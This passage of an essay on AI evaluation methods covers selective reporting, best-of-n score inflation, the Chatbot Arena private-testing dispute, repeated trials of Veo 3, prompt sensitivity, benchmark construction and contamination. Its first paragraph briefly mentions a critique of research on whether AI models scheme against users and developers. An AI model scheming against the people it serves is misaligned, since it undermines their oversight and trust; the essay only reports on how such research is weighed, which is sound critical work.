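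The same applies to reports of alarming behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI models scheme against their users and developers, accepts that anecdotes can usefully illustrate what a model can do. But it warns that researchers can easily cherry-pick them and so mislead readers about how inclined the model is to behave that way.

Some benchmarks consist entirely of selected failures. Crowdworkers are rewarded for finding questions that a model gets wrong, and the test set generally keeps only those. If a model answers 95% of 20,000 attempted questions correctly, the remaining 1,000 can form a benchmark on which it scores zero. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that similar models should also do very badly on such a set, regardless of their ability. The same method could produce a test on which a careful human scores zero, because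 even careful people disagree with the majority answer on some ambiguous questions. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are meaningless as measures of ability. This does not settle whether the sets are useful for comparing models.

Failures also go out of date. Bowman's main example is a text-only reading test that researchers altered in 2017 to make the systems of the day give wrong answers. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on one altered version, but by 2019 another model had reached 69 on that version. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, describes a related error, in which readers take a result from one model in one configuration as proof that "AI can't do X". This is more likely when the abstract does not specify which model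 the researchers tested and how.

### Selecting the best score

A benchmark averages over many items, but a developer can still choose which score to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model on the 900 timetable questions, and every variant has a true success rate of 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will average about 62.5%, which is 2.5 points, or about 1.54 standard errors, above the true rate. The usual 95% interval around that score will contain the true rate only about 78% of the time.

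In practice the overstatement is usually smaller, because the variants are tested on the same questions and their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the overstatement falls to about 1.8 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* that this bias also affects public leaderboards, even when no one hides a result. Ranking models by score tends to put lucky ones at the top. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the difference in sample size, they estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The two largest corrections were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Multimodal, which tests software repairs with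 problem reports that include images, the correction lowered the leader's score from 36.5% to 35.8%. Five of the 12 models scored too close together to be ranked reliably against each other.

The best-known dispute over selected scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. They found no such variants from academic laboratories.

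To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a multimodal model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated private testing but reported the results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, whereas the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

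LMArena, the operator, rejected several of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could submit private variants, subject to capacity, under a policy published in March 2024. It also objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary. Its own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it said would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It attributed the gap between the identical copies to expected noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed sampling luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

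The overlap between the intervals does not refute the criticism, because a developer can benefit from noise even when the scores don't differ significantly. The intervals for the two copies extended roughly 21 points above and below each score. If these were 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and publishing the higher of two such scores would overstate the model's score by about 6 points on average. LMArena's own figure of 11 points is far below 100, but four models scored between the two copies, which were 17 points apart, so 11 points could move a model up a place or two.

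The argument about real differences is stronger. A developer who tests 27 variants and releases the best one has probably found a better model, and that part of the gain is real. But this defence works only if the public gets the variant that was scored. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version to score it separately.

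The operator, now called Arena, has kept private testing but changed how it presents the results. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants before release. If a model received votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had called for every result to be published permanently, including those of private variants, but Arena shares the results of unreleased models privately with their developers. New votes can correct the winning variant's score if luck inflated it, but the public still cannot see how many other variants the developer tried.

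## Repeated trials of the tasks shown in a demonstration

A presenter can remove most of the doubt about discarded attempts by running every task a fixed number of times and reporting all the outcomes. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with Google's video generation model Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They wanted to know whether video models might come to handle almost any visual task on request, as language models do with text tasks.

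Veo 3 received a picture, which became the first frame, and a written instruction, and generated eight seconds of video. One picture showed a maze with a mouse in a corner and a piece of cheese, and the instruction described the mouse finding the cheese without crossing a black line. If the mouse does this in the video, the video contains a solution to the maze.

The study combines a showcase with measurement. Of its 18,384 videos, 744 are from the showcase, in which the researchers ran 62 tasks 12 times each. They used the other 17,640 to measure Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2, on seven tasks, each with its own set of images.

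### What twelve attempts can establish

In the showcase, the researchers themselves judged whether each video solved its task. They treated a success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it solves the task reliably, whatever the random seed.

This is a clear improvement on a gallery of successes, and it lets readers work out how much 12 attempts can show. A model with a true success rate of about 22% has a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row, so a task that failed every time could still have a true rate of up to about 22%. By the same reasoning, a task that succeeded every time could have a true rate as low as about 78%. Each limit in this table is a one-sided 95% bound:

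| Successes in 12 attempts | Example from the showcase | Lowest plausible true rate | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | Adding colour to a picture | 0.4% | 34% |
| 6 | Showing how objects fall on the Moon | 25% | 75% |
| 11 | Outlining the edges in a photograph | 66% | 99.6% |
| 12 | Sharpening a blurred picture | 78% | 100% |

Veo 3 solved 13 of the 62 tasks in all 12 videos it generated for each task. That is good evidence that it usually solves them, but a film studio or a robot maker may need a success rate of 99%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed 299 successes on each task without a failure.

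Five tasks had exactly one success, including popping numbered bubbles in the right order. Under the researchers' rule, a single success suggests an ability. The rule works well when a lucky success is almost impossible, as with sharpening a photograph, but badly when a task has only a few possible outcomes. For example, a model that picked at random among three answers would be right at least once in 12 attempts more than 99% of the time.

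None of the 62 tasks had a success rate of zero. Wiedemer and colleagues put the failures in a separate appendix, without success rates or numbers of attempts. It covers more than a dozen other tasks, such as tying two ropes together, folding a T-shirt and finding a word in a grid of letters. The rates in the showcase average about 62%, but the showcase includes only tasks on which Veo 3 had succeeded at least once, so the average is not an estimate for visual tasks in general.

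### The same instruction with a different picture

For each showcase task, the 12 videos came from one instruction and one starting image, so the success rate applies only to that image. Success rates varied when Wiedemer and colleagues used one instruction for four puzzles in which the model had to draw the missing figure in a sequence. Veo 3 succeeded in 12 of 12 videos with arrows, 10 with growing squares, 9 with shrinking circles and 4 with dots. If they had shown only one puzzle, the model could have looked reliable or only occasionally successful at completing sequences, depending on which puzzle they chose.

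The scoring rule can affect the result even more than the picture does. In another task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person retrieved it with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but only one of those videos showed this without anything passing through the glass. The researchers reported both figures. The first may be suitable for judging whether Veo 3 chooses a sensible tool, but the second is the relevant one for judging its physics.

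### The seven measured tasks

To test the model on new images, the researchers used sets such as 50 photographs for edge detection and 50 random mazes of each size. They usually generated ten videos per image and reported pass@10, here the share of images with at least one correct video. On tasks with graded scores, they took the best score of the ten.

The mazes produced the most convincing evidence of problem-solving. On 5 × 5 grids, Veo 3 reached a pass@10 of 78%, against 14% for Veo 2. With 50 mazes, sampling error cannot explain such a large gap. A program checked every frame for illegal moves, so a video could not pass by jumping over a wall. Nano Banana, Google's image editor, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones.

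Edge detection means drawing the outlines of everything in a photograph. Veo 3's best score in ten attempts was 0.77 out of 1, well below a specialised model's 0.90. The researchers point out that the score is partly unfair, because Veo 3 correctly outlined leaves and tyre treads that were missing from the reference drawings. Yang and colleagues raised a similar objection to short reference captions when they tested GPT-4V. The claim about Veo 3 is easier to check because the researchers print a marked example.

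In a counting task, the model had to line up the one to nine animals in a picture. Veo 3 got the number right in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10) in up to 93% of cases, but a model that guessed a number from one to nine at random would do so in 69% of cases. The researchers calculated this baseline and found that Veo 2 did no better than chance.

Veo 3 did well on visual analogies that involved changes in colour or size, but scored below chance on the other two types, reflections and rotations. Each puzzle showed an object before and after a change, and the model had to apply the same change to another object. A program then matched the result to one of three choices, so the chance level was one third. On reflections and rotations, the model tended to use the wrong axis. A showcase would probably have missed this weakness, because a model that is right only 25% of the time has a 97%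 chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which is enough to pass the test for ability.

### Choosing among ten attempts

A pass@10 score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Veo 3's pass@10 on 5 × 5 mazes was 78%. If all the mazes were equally hard, a single video would succeed only about 14% of the time, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. If Veo 3 instead solved some mazes every time and others never, a single video would succeed 78% of the time. The true rate is somewhere between these two figures. Pass@1 is the more useful score for someone who plans to generate only one video.

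The benefit of ten attempts depends on whether someone can tell which one is right. A user can check a maze solution by following the mouse's path, and a program can do so faster. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest combining repeated attempts with such automatic checks. But a user who asks how many animals are in a photograph and gets the answers 6, 7 and 8 learns little from knowing that one of them is correct.

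Without a way to check the answers, the user might choose the most common one. This helps if the model's mistakes are scattered, but not if it keeps making the same one. Suppose a model rotates an object correctly 25% of the time, around one particular wrong axis 60% of the time, and in some other wrong way the rest of the time. Its pass@10 would be 94%, but the most common of ten answers would be right only about 10% of the time, less often than a single attempt. Wiedemer and colleagues found this pattern in the analogies, where majority-vote scores on reflections and rotations fell as the number of attempts rose.

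The score for a video also depends on which frame is graded. Veo 3 tends to keep things moving after it has solved a task, so the last frame may no longer show the correct solution. For several tasks, the researchers therefore reported one score for the last frame and another for the best frame, which they could identify only by comparing frames with the reference answer.

An eight-second video at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so the best frame of ten videos is the best of 1,920. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which makes the advantage much smaller than that of 1,920 independent attempts. In a test of covering each object in a photograph with its own colour, Veo 3 scored 0.74 by this measure, about the same as Nano Banana's 0.73. The comparison favours Veo 3, because Nano Banana is an image editor and produces only one picture per attempt.

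The researchers also describe a solution. The instruction can ask for a signal at the end of the task, such as a glowing red dot that appears once the mouse reaches the cheese. A user can then pick out the right frame without knowing the answer. Evaluators could do the same and score only the frame the model has marked.

### How much the wording contributes

Wiedemer and colleagues tested ten wordings of one task, in which the model had to complete a coloured pattern so that its right half mirrored its left. They used 25 recognisable shapes, such as letters and hearts, and 25 random patterns. Depending on the wording, the success rate of a single attempt ranged from 8% to 48% on the shapes and from 4% to 68% on the random patterns. These differences are far too large to be noise, even with so few images.

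Some of the difference comes from vague instructions. The 4% score came from a prompt to complete the pattern, with no mention of symmetry. But the model also scored only 8% on the random patterns when it was clearly instructed to fill the cells on the right to mirror the pattern on the left. With the short request "Reflect this pattern along the central, vertical axis", which is roughly what an ordinary user might write, it scored 28% on the shapes and 40% on the random patterns.

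Veo 3 did not always receive the instruction that the researchers typed, because Google's programming interface uses a language model to rewrite prompts. That model might solve the task and include the answer in the rewritten prompt, so that the video model only has to draw it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably happened with a small Sudoku, which the system solved in 8 of 12 videos. They treat the rewriter and the video generator as a single system.

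This is a sensible choice for anyone who wants to know what the product can do, but the paper's title makes a claim about video models. To support that claim, the researchers checked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model that accepts images, could solve key tasks from the picture alone. It could not reliably solve mazes, symmetry tasks or a robot navigation task, so the rewriter is unlikely to have supplied complete solutions to those. The rewriter could still have added useful details, for instance that the walls must not move. The researchers did not report the same check for most of the showcase.

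Later work suggests that such help can be substantial. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, trained a language model to study the starting image, work out the solution and write a more explicit prompt. They tested it with Wan2.2, an open video model that they left unchanged, on 327 tasks whose answers appear in the last frame. The new prompts alone raised the average score from 26.65 to 44.48, and the score on spatial tasks from 1.32 to 36.25.

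Luo and colleagues designed their rewriter for this kind of task, so an ordinary rewriter may contribute less. The one built into another version, Wan2.5, raised that model's average from 31.34 to 41.06. These figures don't apply directly to Veo 3, but they show why researchers testing the video model alone should switch the rewriter off, or at least compare results with and without it.

### Is the measured performance a lower bound?

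Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results are "a lower bound on the model's true capabilities", because a model that fails one version of a task might succeed at another. For example, a maze could be a black-and-white grid, a video game or a photograph of an apartment, and the requested solution could be a line or a moving object. They also apply this argument to the tasks in their appendix of failures.

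The model's true success rate with the prompt used is, almost by definition, a lower bound on its rate with the best possible prompt. But the measured rate can still be too high. A model can do unusually well in twelve attempts by chance, and chance probably also raised the score of the best of ten prompts. Pass@10 and best-frame scores are also higher than the rate for a single attempt and a frame chosen in advance, so they are not lower bounds on that rate.

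If a model has failed every trial of a task, the lower bound on its performance is zero, a bound that holds for any model on any task. Veo 3 might be able to fold a T-shirt with another prompt, but a lower bound of zero gives no reason to believe that it can.

The claim does not hold for an ordinary user's success rate. The researchers describe their results as best-effort estimates with "carefully chosen prompts", and most users will put less effort into theirs. In the symmetry task, the short request scored 20 points lower than the best wording on the shapes and 28 points lower on the random patterns. The published figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a user who types the first thing that comes to mind. The gap may shrink as users learn what works, and the paper's advice on prompting should help them.

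### Tests by other researchers

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*. Five experts selected cases from existing benchmarks in 12 categories, including mazes, rotating objects, charts and medical scans. The team generated six videos for each prompt with Veo 3 and concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Veo 3 could find a large, conspicuous object and follow a short path, but it almost always failed in mazes with many branches. When asked to zoom in on a medical scan, it distorted the organs.

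Six attempts are weaker evidence than 12. If all six fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 39%. But rejecting a claim of reliability takes much less evidence than establishing one. A model with a true success rate of 95% would fail two or more of six attempts only about 3% of the time, so two failures are already a good reason to doubt that a model is reliable. This conclusion is consistent with the showcase, since Wiedemer and colleagues had already reported low rates on many reasoning tasks. The two teams mainly disagree about how much weight to give an occasional success.

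Guo and colleagues also turned 59 of their cases into a benchmark, MME-CoF, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 4, none of the six models reached an average of 2. OpenAI's Sora 2 came first with 1.72, and Veo 3 scored 1.45. With so few prompts, each average could have a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between the two may be noise. The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign that the models replay familiar patterns instead of reasoning, but the scores alone cannot establish why the models often fail.

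Several teams have found that a video can look good and still get the task wrong. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported in *ViGoR-Bench* that Kling 1.6, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 77.0% for visual quality and 1.6% for reasoning success. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a graded score for the whole video and the second is the share of final frames with the correct solution. Kling's visual quality on the final frame was 52.5%, still far above its reasoning success.

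Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro solved 8.4% and 10.1% of the same tasks. Scoring the final frame may have hurt Veo 3 in particular, because it tends to keep animating after the task is complete. Still, Nano Banana solved 16.3% with single images. Wiedemer and colleagues had taken Nano Banana's failure on irregular mazes as a sign that solving visual tasks step by step in video helps, but the video models showed no such advantage on this wider set of tasks.

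*MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for partial solutions by listing the steps that a correct video must contain for each of 303 cases. Veo 3.1 completed about 56% of the steps, the best result among seven models. Kling 2.1 had the highest score for visual quality, 65.1%, but completed only 13.8% of the steps. Asked to zoom in gradually and find a handbag, it instead produced a well-rendered forest with moving branches.

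Written hints raised the average step score for six of the seven models, which fits the evidence on prompt rewriting. Hints could also cause errors, as when one described how an elf should move and a model added a second elf to carry out the movement. The team compared the step score with human ratings of ten videos and found a correlation of 0.61. The correlation for pass@5, which is based on the last frame, was −0.41. Ten videos are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, so the check does little to show which measure is better.

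Newer models still failed most of the time in a test published in August 2026. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used realistic pictures and 27 kinds of task, such as driving a toy car through a maze or packing a bag. Its main score multiplies progress towards the goal by adherence to the rules. Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance, scored highest with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Seedance completed the task without breaking any rule in 14.0% of its videos, and Veo 3.1 did so in 5.3%. People solved 97.1% of the tasks.

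The gap between models and people is real but hard to interpret exactly, because people could draw a path on the picture or explain their answer aloud, while a model had to produce a flawless video. The researchers also kept a type of task only if at least one model solved an easy example and at least one failed. This makes the benchmark good at distinguishing between models, but it also makes the overall scores depend partly on how the team chose the tasks.

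Seedance's 14.0% is a success rate for single attempts, while the 78% that Veo 3 achieved on small mazes is a pass@10. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model with a 14% success rate would have a pass@10 of 78%. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't show that the two performed equally well, but it does show that the same performance can be reported as either figure. Users also pay for every attempt. At the $0.20 per second that He and colleagues list for Veo 3.1, ten eight-second videos would cost $16.

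He and colleagues also investigated why the models fail by writing prompts that described the whole solution as explicitly as possible. Some models improved, but only to a limited extent. The models often cannot produce the right video even when the prompt contains the answer, so working out the answer is not their only difficulty.

Another experiment by He and colleagues concerns how video models solve problems. Wiedemer and colleagues had compared the sequence of frames in a video to the written steps by which a language model works through a problem, and called it a "chain-of-frames". But many video models also work through another sequence, starting with random noise and removing it over dozens of steps. For the experiment, He and colleagues looked at the unfinished videos of four open models during this process. A wrong solution turned into a right one in fewer than 1% of the transitions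 they examined, while one wrong solution replaced another in up to 25%. These models seem to settle on an answer early and then mostly refine its appearance. Whether Veo does the same is unknown, because outsiders cannot inspect its unfinished videos.

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues published a benchmark, VWG-Bench, alongside their prompt rewriter. They generated three videos for each of its 380 cases. Veo 3.1 scored highest, with 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, just ahead of Sora 2 with 3.44. Veo 3.1 also beat Sora 2 on MME-CoF-Pro, but Sora 2 led on VGI-Bench, by 36.7 to 32.0. The three teams chose different tasks and scored them differently, so the order of these two models depends on the benchmark.

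## Benchmark scores and how far they generalize

Every benchmark score depends on choices about which questions to ask and how to mark the answers, but product announcements usually show only the final percentage.

MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, is a useful example because its makers documented most of their choices. Its questions come from an older benchmark, *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), which has about 11,500 questions in 30 subjects, with pictures such as charts, maps and chemical structures. A partly different team built a harder test from these questions in *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

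### From exam questions to a percentage

To select questions that require the picture, the team gave the MMMU questions to four text-only language models, ten times each, and discarded any that at least three of the models usually answered correctly. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions at random in each subject. Experts removed 70 that had no clear connection to their pictures, which left 1,730. Because the subjects have nearly equal numbers of questions, music counts for about as much as clinical medicine, regardless of what people ask models about. Each subject also has too few questions to measure performance in it precisely. With 60 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

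MMMU questions usually had four answer options, and MMMU-Pro raised the number to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the additional wrong answers, another model filtered them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and its score fell from 64.7% to 54.0% with the added options.

Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of this fall. Random guessing scored 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the longer lists. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it couldn't solve a question, it would have to solve about 53% of the questions to score 64.7% with the original options, and it would then score about 59% with the longer lists. Its actual score was 5 points lower, so some of the new wrong answers probably caused it to miss questions it had solved with the original options.

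The team also made a second version of every question by photographing it on a screen or taking a screenshot, with varied backgrounds and fonts. In this version the model has to read everything, including the question, from the image.

Yue and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. One asked directly for the letter of the correct option, and the other asked the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. The published score is the higher of the two results. The difference can be large. On the typed questions with ten options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% with the direct prompt and 55.0% with the step-by-step prompt. Taking the higher result also raises scores slightly by chance, but with this many questions the effect should be less than a point.

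A program then has to find the chosen letter in each reply. When Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) ran MMMU-Pro and two other benchmarks for *Promptception*, a script searched for the letter, and if it found none, a small language model tried to infer which option the reply meant. They checked the results for two models by hand on one benchmark, and the extracted letter matched a human reading more than 99% of the time. They counted unusable replies as wrong, except that they left out questions GPT-4o refused to answer on safety grounds. A model that answers 1,000 of 1,730 questions correctly and refuses 50 would score 57.8% if refusals count as errors and 59.5% if those questions are left out.

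The overall MMMU-Pro score is the average of the results on the typed questions with ten options and on the photographed ones. These were the two leading models in 2024:

| Model | Typed questions | Photographed questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 54.0% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o comes first only because the photographed questions count for half the score. Each result also has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

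Yue and colleagues also estimate that human experts would score 73% to 85%, but no experts took the new test. They based the estimate on experts' answers to the original MMMU questions and assumed that people would do equally well with photographs.

### What a score adds to a set of examples

A score of 51.9% is a success rate on a stated set of questions, which a collection of chosen examples cannot provide.

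Other researchers can also repeat the measurement. On the typed questions with four options, Yue and colleagues reported 42.8% for an open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and a year later Ismithdeen and colleagues measured 43.1%. For GPT-4o, the two teams reported 64.7% and 53.5%. Both teams published their prompts, so a reader can find a likely explanation for this gap. Ismithdeen and colleagues got the lower score when they asked for the letter alone, and between 64.6% and 68.0% when they used step-by-step prompts. The teams also tested different releases of GPT-4o, but that is less likely to be the cause.

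A shared test also allows comparisons between many models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a general ranking not specific to images, placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 60 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor from two months earlier. A gallery of new examples for each release could not show such a gain, because the examples would change along with the model.

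Benchmark scores can track progress only if the test stays the same. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU and 51.9% on MMMU-Pro, so plotting both scores on one line would falsely suggest that the model had got worse.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

A benchmark usually has many questions but only one prompt wording, which is fine if the wording makes little difference. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) warned in *Can We Count on LLMs?* that evaluators often assume this without checking. They traced the mistake to what Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

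Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks 20 of each and happens to choose easier nouns, while another picks a different 20 of each and happens to choose easier verbs. If each tests several hundred people, both may get statistically significant results that contradict each other. Testing more people makes each result more certain for the chosen words, but doesn't show whether it would hold for other words. Both experimenters treated their word list as a fixed effect, a factor that makes no difference to the general conclusion, when it was a random effect, a factor that varies and that they needed to sample.

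Evaluators make the same mistake if they test a model on thousands of questions with one prompt and then describe the result as the model's ability. To see how much this could matter, Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4 simple tasks with text only. In one task, the model had to count how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches. They ran 500 trials for each combination of wording and list length, with a new list each time. One wording put the question before the list and the other put it after. They also tried the first wording with two rarer words, "airedale" and "aspidistra":

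| Items in the list | Question first | List first | Question first, rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

A score of 61.2% in 500 trials has a usual 95% interval of about 4.3 points either way, but moving the question to the end changed the score by 27.4 points. The interval correctly describes the uncertainty from sampling lists but omits the uncertainty from choosing a wording, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound on the true margin of error.

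The effect of changing a task is also hard to predict. Attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of 11 numbers from 68.4% to 89.6%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting 11 numbers from 94.9% to 52.0%. An evaluator who tested only one of these tasks could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The percentages are out of date. GPT-4 is an old model, and the prompts asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning or a computer program, either of which makes counting much easier. The argument about margins of error still applies, because it does not depend on the model.

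### The same problem with images

Ismithdeen and colleagues provide a more recent counterpart with images and video. They tested ten multimodal models with up to 61 prompts each and left the questions and pictures unchanged. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, the choice of prompt decided whether GPT-4o or InternVL2.5-38B, an open model, came out ahead:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
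| Answer directly with the letter | 53.5% | 59.3% |
| Answer in the form "Answer:" plus the letter | 61.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o's best step-by-step prompt | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Average over prompts, without the extremes | 57.8% | 57.9% |

The two models are tied when their scores are averaged over the prompts, but a company could have claimed a clear win for either one by publishing only the first or the third row.

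Wording alone doesn't explain all of this variation. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning also changes the task, because it lets the model do more work before it answers. A closer parallel to Ball's experiment is the difference between two short prompts. GPT-4o scored 61.3% with the second prompt in the table but 52.7% when asked to respond only with the letter. Some of the other prompts were not meant to be equivalent. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 18.3%, below the chance level of about 25%, when the prompt asked it to act as a careless student. It would be odd to count that as a weakness, since the model was following the instruction.

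The scores can show how much uncertainty a single prompt leaves. If a is the standard error from the choice of questions, b is the standard deviation between wordings, and m is the number of wordings tried, then:

total standard error = √( a² + b²/m )

For GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro, the uncertainty from the choice of questions (a) is about 1.2 points. The uncertainty from the prompt's wording (b) is about 3.9 points if the "careless student" prompt is left out. With one wording, the total is therefore about 4.1 points. Four times as many questions would halve a but reduce the total only to about 3.9, while ten wordings with the original questions would reduce it to about 1.7. These figures assume that the researchers' prompts are a fair sample of what users write, which is doubtful because some were designed to hinder the model. But the figures show why an evaluator with money for more trials may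 do better to spend it on new wordings than on new questions.

The models in this study date from 2024, and wording may matter less for some newer ones. *PARC* (2025) found that all 22 vision-language models it tested were sensitive to changes in both the wording and the image, including changes in lighting. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), however, rewording the question or the request made little difference to the accuracy of a model specially trained to rely on either an image or its caption, as requested. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect of wording for each model.

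### When the reference answers are wrong

Benchmark scores can also understate a model's ability. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues examined why multimodal models seemed poor at naming what is in a photograph (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, CVPR 2026). Researchers usually test this skill with ImageNet-1k, which gives each photograph one label from a list of 1,000, such as "espresso" or "laptop".

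Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 of these photographs, covering 625 of the 1,000 classes. About 38% showed objects from more than one class, so a model could correctly name something in the picture and still get no credit. For nearly 10%, the new set of valid labels did not include the original one. Another 4% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

With the new labels, the scores of multimodal models rose much more than those of traditional classifiers, which had learned from ImageNet's own training pictures:

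| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal) | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| EVA-02 (traditional classifier) | 90.1% | 90.0% |

With the new labels, the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Some of the gains come from more generous marking, since the researchers accepted any valid label and counted every answer as correct for pictures that showed nothing on ImageNet's list of labels. Leaving those pictures out widens the gap only slightly, to about 8.0 points. The most likely explanation for the narrower gap is that EVA-02 had learned how ImageNet's pictures were labelled, including the mistakes. On pictures whose single correct label differed from the original one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

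The new labels are not perfect either. Annotators saw a list of model predictions while they worked, which may have influenced them. In a second round, they reviewed difficult pictures for which GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, and in about half of these cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

The format of the test mattered even more than the labels. On a sample of 625 photographs with their original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it had to choose between the right label and three random ones. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were labels that a classifier often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 labels. The 99.6% score mostly shows how easy the random options were to rule out.

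A strict marking rule can understate how well a model recognises objects. LLaVA-OneVision-72B often ignored the list of labels and replied with a name of its own, which the usual rule counts as wrong. Under that rule, it scored 43.4% on the original labels. The score rose to 52.7% when Kisel and colleagues matched each such reply to the listed label closest in meaning, and to 62.0% when they let the model name the object freely and then matched its answer to the list. Someone building an app that needs an exact label from a fixed list might prefer the lowest figure, but it is a poor measure of whether the model recognised the object.

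### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, usually raises scores. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images from the internet, and benchmark builders often find their questions there too. A model may then recall an answer that it appears to work out. In *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this problem data leakage and use "contamination" for faulty reference answers, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

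Suppose a model can work out half the answers in a benchmark and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the questions. It will score 55% instead of 50%. More questions from the same source would not reveal the error, since the model might have memorised a tenth of those too. Contamination also distorts comparisons between models if only some of them were trained on the test.

MMMU-Pro's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and some of the questions may be online with their answers. The longer lists of options and the photographs make it harder for a model to rely on having memorized an item in its exact form, but they give less protection if the model has memorized the fact in the answer.

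Ball and colleagues avoided the problem by generating each list at random just before using it. A list of 20 mangoes and peaches has more than a million possible versions, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the one in the test. Random generation works for counting and arithmetic but would be difficult for questions about real medical scans. Kisel and colleagues had not yet published their new labels, so no model could have learned them.

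Li, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping part of a benchmark secret and replacing its contents from time to time. Both measures help against memorisation, but outsiders cannot check a secret answer key for the kind of mistakes that Kisel's team found in ImageNet. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so evaluators have to rerun older models on them before they can tell whether newer models have improved.

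### Whether a score measures the ability in its name

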